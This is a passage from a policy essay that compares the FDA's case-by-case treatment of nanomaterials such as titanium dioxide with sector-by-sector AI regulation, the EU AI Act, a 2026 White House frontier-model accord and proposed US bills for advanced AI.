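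Nobody has produced comparable evidence for titanium dioxide in food, and CSPI itself accepts that there is no direct proof that it causes cancer. That may justify keeping the approval, but it is a poor reason for taking more than three years to answer the petition, because the FDA could have refused it and published its reasons.

### Skin, lungs and medicines

EFSA's opinion covers swallowing the pigment, so it does little to settle the older argument over sunscreen. Titanium dioxide's best-known cancer hazard comes from inhaling it. The International Agency for Research on Cancer classifies inhaled titanium dioxide as possibly carcinogenic to humans, based on sufficient evidence in animals and inadequate evidence in people. The French health agency ANSES found no cancer concern from swallowing it or putting it on the skin, according to COT's *Fifth draft statement on the safety of Titanium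 Dioxide (E171)* (2024), which summarizes earlier reviews.

In 2017 the EU chemicals agency's risk committee also judged the substance a suspected carcinogen when inhaled. The EU's General Court annulled the resulting classification in 2022, finding that the committee had erred in assessing a key study, and the EU's highest court upheld that judgment in 2025. Because the concern was about inhalation, a loose powder or spray can raise different safety questions from a sunscreen lotion, even if they contain the same particles.

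The EU has also kept titanium dioxide in medicines, although it banned the pigment in foods such as cake icing. In August 2025 the European Commission published the European Medicines Agency's view that the risk in medicines was negligible, according to Precheza's *The European Food Safety Authority accepts that the risks from titanium dioxide* (2025). Precheza makes the pigment and so has an interest in that conclusion, but different rules for food and medicines are roughly what one would expect from product-by-product regulation.

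### Europe's rules for nanomaterials in cosmetics

EU cosmetics law is a better example of rules aimed specifically at nanomaterials. A company must generally notify the European Commission six months before it sells a cosmetic containing a nanomaterial, and must put "nano" in brackets after the ingredient's name on the label. Nanoscale colours, preservatives and sunscreen filters go through a separate approval process. If the Commission has doubts about a notified material, it can ask its scientific advisers for an opinion.

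In March 2024 the Commission banned twelve nanomaterials from cosmetics, including forms of copper, silver, gold and platinum, and set limits on nanoscale hydroxyapatite, a mineral used in toothpaste. Its advisers had seen reasons for concern, such as the chance that particles would enter the body and build up in organs, and companies had not supplied enough data to settle the matter. The bans did not follow a run of injuries. The FDA has no matching ban, and cosmetic ingredients other than colours generally do not need its approval.

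In this case, the nano-specific system required companies to tell regulators which products contained the materials. The regulators asked for evidence, and companies whose evidence was weak lost their market. The American system could not easily have done this. Some of the banned ingredients may have been harmless, but the FDA had not reached a more relaxed view of the same evidence, because US law had never required companies to send it to the agency.

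Allan, Belz and colleagues (2021), in *Regulatory landscape of nanotechnology and nanoplastics from a global perspective*, warn that an overly broad definition of nanomaterials would give regulators more information than they could handle and impose high costs on companies. The group, which includes scientists from the FDA, EFSA and the European Commission, also points out that the EU's general definition does not separate hazardous materials from harmless ones.

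### What the FDA did not know about food

In February 2010 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the FDA oversaw "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS) ingredients, which need no approval. It found that engineered nanomaterials could enter the food supply as GRAS ingredients without the FDA's knowledge. Even companies that chose to notify the agency did not have to identify nanomaterials, so the FDA could not tell how widely food companies used them. Canada and the EU required companies to submit ingredients containing engineered nanomaterials to regulators before sale.

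This is the strongest evidence against the American approach, and it doesn't require proof of harm. The FDA's 2014 food guidance is not binding, so it did not remove the problem.

US officials have since proposed a rule that would close much of the gap for all ingredients, including nanoscale ones. The rule, put forward in August 2026, would require food manufacturers to notify regulators before introducing new ingredients, according to Scripps News' *Trump officials propose new scrutiny of food additives and ingredients* (2026). This could achieve much of what the critics wanted from a nano-specific requirement, provided that companies had to report particle size and could not treat a finer version of an old ingredient as the same ingredient.

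### Is there a hazard common to nanomaterials?

Defenders of the FDA can fairly argue that in two decades toxicologists have found little evidence of a danger shared by nanomaterials as a class. *Nanoparticles and their significant risks* (Skonieczna, Nazarko and colleagues, 2026), a review of nanoparticles used mainly as drug carriers, reports that the toxicity of the best-studied inorganic ones depends on size, shape, composition, surface charge and clumping. These findings support the Task Force's 2007 argument against a rule based on size alone.

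The same review describes limits in the evidence for this argument. Most of the toxicity studies are preclinical, laboratories lack standard test methods, and researchers often test a whole particle without separating the effects of its core, its coating and the drug inside. These inconsistent methods make studies hard to compare, which could hide a pattern common to many nanomaterials. The evidence for assessing nanomaterials case by case is stronger than the evidence that those now on sale are safe.

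The small number of reported injuries also proves little, because cosmetics and supplement companies long had no duty to report them. Even mandatory reporting works best for harm that is quick and unusual, as with Feraheme. Suppose a food colour raised the lifetime rate of a common cancer from 40 people in 1,000 to 41. Patients and doctors would have no reason to blame the colour, so nobody would report it. To find the extra case, researchers would have to compare large numbers of people who ate a lot of the colour with people who ate little. That would be hard to do for titanium dioxide, because American food labels can list it simply as "artificial color".

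## What the precedent shows about sector-by-sector AI rules

Hardly anyone who argues about AI regulation cites the FDA's nanotechnology policy, though some writers draw on nanotechnology more broadly. Andrew Maynard and Sean Dudley argued in 2023 that its history held lessons for newer technologies, and the legal scholar Gary Marchant and his co-authors have studied it, along with other fields, for lessons about voluntary codes and standards. Neither argument depends on what the FDA decided in 2007. Former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb has advised regulators to begin with established processes, which is also the Task Force's principle, though he wasn't referring to the Task Force.

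People who cite the FDA in the AI debate usually have drug approval in mind. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) grew out of calls for scrutiny of AI before it reaches the market. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues for "approval regulation" of frontier models, the most capable AI models. These advocates cite the FDA to support regulating AI before its release, although the agency declined to regulate nanotechnology as a class.

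### The White House memos

The closest thing to a link between the two policies is a White House document, *Principles for Regulation and Oversight of Emerging Technologies* (Holdren, Sunstein and Siddiqui 2011). Issued on 11 March 2011, it set out how federal agencies should oversee fields such as nanotechnology, synthetic biology and genetic engineering. Under these principles, agencies should avoid "stigmatizing new technologies" and consider not regulating a technology if nothing distinctive about it or its application raises a significant issue.

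A memo of 9 June applied these principles to nanotechnology. According to a Widener Law blog post, officials told agencies not to judge all its applications "intrinsically benign or harmful" without scientific grounds, and said agencies such as the FDA already took this approach. In the White House announcement, *Responsible Realization of Nanotechnology's Full Potential*, Kalil (2011) cited the president's science advisers, who wanted regulators to consider all of a material's properties, not just its size. The FDA now uses the "benign or harmful" phrase on its own policy page, so the officials and the FDA probably influenced each other.

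The memos did not lead every agency to the same policy. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates pesticides, released a proposal alongside the June memo. The EPA would presume that the nanoscale version of an approved pesticide ingredient was potentially different from the coarse version, and even from other nanoscale versions, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *US Government Issues Policy Framework For Regulation Of Nanomaterials* (2011). Companies could rebut the presumption with data. Widener Law saw this as softer than the EPA's earlier intention to treat every nanoscale ingredient as new. But the proposal still went further than the FDA, so a regulator could follow the White House principles and presume that a technology made a difference, as long as evidence could overturn the presumption.

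In November 2020 the White House budget director issued the equivalent document for AI, *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Vought 2020). It cites neither of the 2011 memos, but it does cite two executive orders that the March 2011 memo also relied on. Six of its ten principles have close counterparts in the March memo: public participation, scientific integrity, risk assessment, costs and benefits, flexibility and coordination. One sentence, on consistent risk assessment "across various agencies and various technologies", is almost the same in both. The drafters may have reused the older text or a common source. But the White House applied most of the shared principles to regulation in general, so the resemblance is weak evidence that anyone saw nanotechnology as a precedent for AI.

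The 2020 guidance also covers less than its title suggests, because it focuses on "narrow" AI, which learns to do specialized tasks. Vought's January draft had explicitly excluded "strong" or "general" AI, including systems that could match or exceed humans across many fields, and had called such applications "more theoretical". The final version dropped that sentence but kept the focus on narrow AI. So the White House was not claiming that its approach would work for the systems that now worry regulators most.

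### The argument for regulating by use

The case for sectoral regulation starts with the fact that AI is hard to define. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research group that favours regulatory restraint, notes that the term covers everything from pattern recognition in factory quality control to models that write text and code, and argues that no single framework could govern all of these efficiently. A rule broad enough to cover them would burden many harmless products, and one written for current systems might not cover future ones.

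The risk also depends on the use. A program that misreads one image in a hundred may be good enough for sorting holiday photographs but not for finding tumours. Vought told agencies to compare an AI application's risks with those of whatever it would replace. Agencies can only do that once they know the use, because a tumour detector has to be compared with a radiologist, or with no scan at all.

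Existing agencies know these fields and have laws to enforce. As ICLE notes, laws against deception, discrimination and unsafe products apply whether or not a company used an algorithm. The nanotechnology precedent supports this part of the argument fairly well. The Task Force found both harmful and harmless lipid vesicles at the same scale, and a rule for "AI" would group products that have even less in common.

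ICLE also argues for waiting, because regulators who act before they understand a technology may impose costs that are hard to reverse, while a delay lets them learn. Its precedent is a 2004 law on commercial spaceflight, which barred new safety regulations until 2023 unless a serious incident occurred. But waiting is valuable only if the regulator receives information in the meantime. Under the spaceflight law, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still oversaw every launch and landing and could investigate accidents. The FDA also waited on cosmetics, but it learned much less because companies did not have to tell it what they were selling.

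### Four conditions for the analogy

The FDA's experience suggests that sectoral regulation can manage a new technology without special rules if four conditions hold:

- A regulator is responsible for each use.
- The regulator can demand data before sale.
- It can tell when a product contains the technology.
- The risk arises in the finished product.

Nanoscale drugs largely meet these conditions, while cosmetics fall short on data before sale and on detection.

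Software that looks for tumours in medical scans is more like a drug. The FDA regulates it and generally reviews it before sale, and the maker has to explain what the software does. By May 2024 the agency had approved more than 800 devices that used AI, according to *Certified Safe*. The main dangers are missed tumours and false alarms, which arise when doctors use the finished product. The maker can estimate how often these errors happen by running the software on scans from patients whose diagnoses are already known.

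The FDA's approval process suits software less well if the software keeps learning after sale. The agency designed the process for fixed products such as pacemakers, so an improvement to the software could require another review. In December 2024 it finalized guidance that lets makers describe changes in advance, along with how they will test and monitor them, as ICLE explains. This is much like the FDA's response to nanotechnology, but guidance has more force here because makers need the agency's authorization anyway.

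A doctor could also show the same scan to a general-purpose model, which is used across many sectors. US law defines a medical device largely by its intended use, so a developer that does not offer its model for diagnosis may never have to submit it to the FDA. The rules left a similar loophole for the mineral powder in the earlier example, which needed authorization to tint a lipstick but not to thicken one.

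General-purpose models meet the four conditions much less well. The regulators of hospitals, banks and airlines are not responsible for the models themselves. A developer releasing a model is not selling a drug, a loan or an aircraft, so no sectoral regulator has an obvious reason to demand data before release.

It can also be hard to tell when a product contains such a model. A bank may buy a service without knowing which model runs it, and its regulator may know even less. But only a few companies build the most capable models, so a government can find these developers far more easily than the FDA could find nanoparticles in thousands of face creams.

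A general-purpose model can pose risks before anyone builds a sector-specific product with it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) said had unprecedented cyber capabilities. Someone could steal a model like that, or its developer could lose control of it, during testing. A medical device reviewer would have no part in preventing either.

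The Task Force's reasoning arguably supports reviewing AI models directly when several sectors use them. It favoured separate reviews because results did not carry over from one material to the next, but some results do carry over when a hospital and a bank use the same model. If attackers can trick the model into ignoring its instructions at the bank, they may be able to do the same at the hospital. Testing for that weakness once, at the developer, makes more sense than hoping every sector's regulator finds it. The hospital's regulator would still have to judge whether the model was accurate enough to recommend a drug dose.

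### Limits of the existing agencies

A sectoral regulator may want more power than existing law gives it. FDA officials told the Government Accountability Office in 2024 that updated legal authorities would help them oversee AI devices. Supporters of sectoral regulation can reply that Congress could expand the FDA's powers, as it did for cosmetics in 2022, without creating an AI regulator. This is a good reply, but supporters who make it can no longer claim that existing law is enough.

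ICLE also criticizes existing law, mostly for being too strict. For example, pilots need medical certificates, which makes no sense for software that flies an aircraft. In January 2018, General Motors asked the road safety regulator to exempt a self-driving car from some of its standards. The agency took 15 months to ask for public comment, and the company withdrew its petition in 2020 without a final decision. Existing agencies can miss the risks of a new technology, but they can also block products that might be safer than what they replace.

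An agency with enough authority may still fail to ask whether an AI product works. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) defends sectoral regulation as a check on AI products that cannot do what their makers promise. But it criticizes the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces discrimination law at work, for addressing only bias in its guidance on hiring tools, and not whether the tools predicted what they were supposed to predict. A program that picked applicants at random might pass a test for bias and still be worthless to an employer.

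Regulators that lack authority can ask companies to volunteer information, but the EPA had little success when it tried. In January 2008 it invited companies to report on their nanoscale materials. By that December, 29 companies and trade associations had sent information on 123 materials, and only four had agreed to join a more detailed stage that could involve new testing. In its interim report, the EPA estimated that about 90% of the nanoscale materials likely to be on sale had not been reported. The programme was less than a year old and had given the agency some new data, but the EPA later concluded that it needed compulsory reporting, and in 2017 it issued a rule requiring it.

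Sectoral regulators may also miss problems that cross their boundaries. If one model gives bad advice to hospitals, lenders and employers, each agency might see a few odd cases in its own field and blame the company that used the model. The White House usually responds by asking agencies to coordinate. The June 2011 memo set up a working group to choose common terms for nanotechnology, and in 2020 Vought wanted agencies to share their experience with AI.

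Coordination has a mixed record, however. The FDA and the EPA released their 2011 proposals together but, as Steptoe pointed out, defined their subject differently. The FDA's draft considered size-dependent effects, while the EPA based its definition on size and rejected tests of "unique or novel properties" as too subjective to work in regulation. Each definition may have suited its own field, but a company selling the same particles for a pesticide and a food package would have had to deal with both.

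### Common definitions, separate decisions

Governments can combine the two approaches by setting common definitions or reporting duties for a technology and leaving most decisions to sectoral regulators. ICLE opposes most AI-specific rules, but it gives a good reason for common definitions. A company that sells hiring software in New York City, Colorado and California must track three definitions, each with its own duties.

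Nanotechnology shows how much work a definition requires. The European Commission first recommended the EU's threshold of half the particles in 2011, but laboratories had no agreed way to count the particles in every kind of powder, and different instruments could give different results. From 2013 to 2017, the EU-funded NanoDefine project compared the available methods and worked out which ones suited which materials. Laboratories could start with cheaper screening tests and use electron microscopes when the result was unclear.

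*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) uses NanoDefine as a case study for AI. One of its lessons is that governments should establish standards for definitions and measurement early. That seems right, but governments could still measure the wrong property accurately. Better particle counting would not have brought the food colour E171 under the EU's definition, for example.

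AI law already has a similar problem. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic" risks if training it took more than a set amount of computation. Developers can estimate this amount fairly well, but like particle size it is only a rough guide to danger, since a smaller model could be more capable than an older, larger one. Such a threshold is easier to defend if crossing it only triggers a duty to report or run tests, because the regulator can then examine the model itself.

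Malta has tried another combination, described in *A Pragmatic Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Its national technology regulator offers voluntary assurance for AI systems, which regulators in fields such as finance and health can then make compulsory, so they don't each have to build the same technical expertise. The arrangement does less for risks that arise before a model enters any sector, because nobody can make the checks compulsory at that stage.

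### Proposals in late 2026

In March 2026 the White House firmly backed sectoral regulation. Its National Policy Framework set out legislation it wanted from Congress, as CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* explains. The White House opposed any new federal rulemaking body for AI and favoured existing regulators and industry-led standards, according to an excerpt in PYMNTS. It also wanted to stop states from regulating AI development.

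The administration changed its approach to frontier models after the Mythos announcement. In September, six companies signed the administration's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which includes independent audits and internal controls. Duball described this as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. According to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), company leaders and the chairs of the administration's AI task force agreed on 3 December to deadlines for parts of the accord, which remains nonbinding. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

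The EPA's experience is a reason to be cautious about this accord, but the comparison is limited. The EPA could not get most companies to take part, while the White House needs only a handful and already has several of the largest. It will be harder to make sure that the auditors see enough and that a company acts on a bad result when no law requires it to.

The EU's AI Act regulates both the uses of AI and the underlying models. It sorts AI systems by risk, largely according to their use, and puts the heaviest duties on high-risk ones. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the EU had to modify the law in a hurry to deal with generative models. The final version puts duties on developers of general-purpose models, whatever the eventual product, and requires developers of models with systemic risks to assess and reduce those risks. This history is fairly good evidence against a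 purely use-based law, because the EU's drafters started close to one and found that it left out an important part of the technology.

Members of Congress have proposed three measures that would go further than the White House accord. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator for advanced AI in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Because they deal with models, they could work alongside sectoral regulation, and the FDA would presumably still review tumour-detection software.

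The three proposals differ mainly in how much they leave to the companies and outside testers. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect write the administration's current practice into law. Both acts rely on independent organizations for testing.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Of the proposals, it therefore most directly addresses risks that arise before any product exists. It would also let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain new capabilities, and require human oversight of their development. The Commerce Secretary's power to order emergency halts would take effect almost immediately,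 but most other measures would take 18 months.
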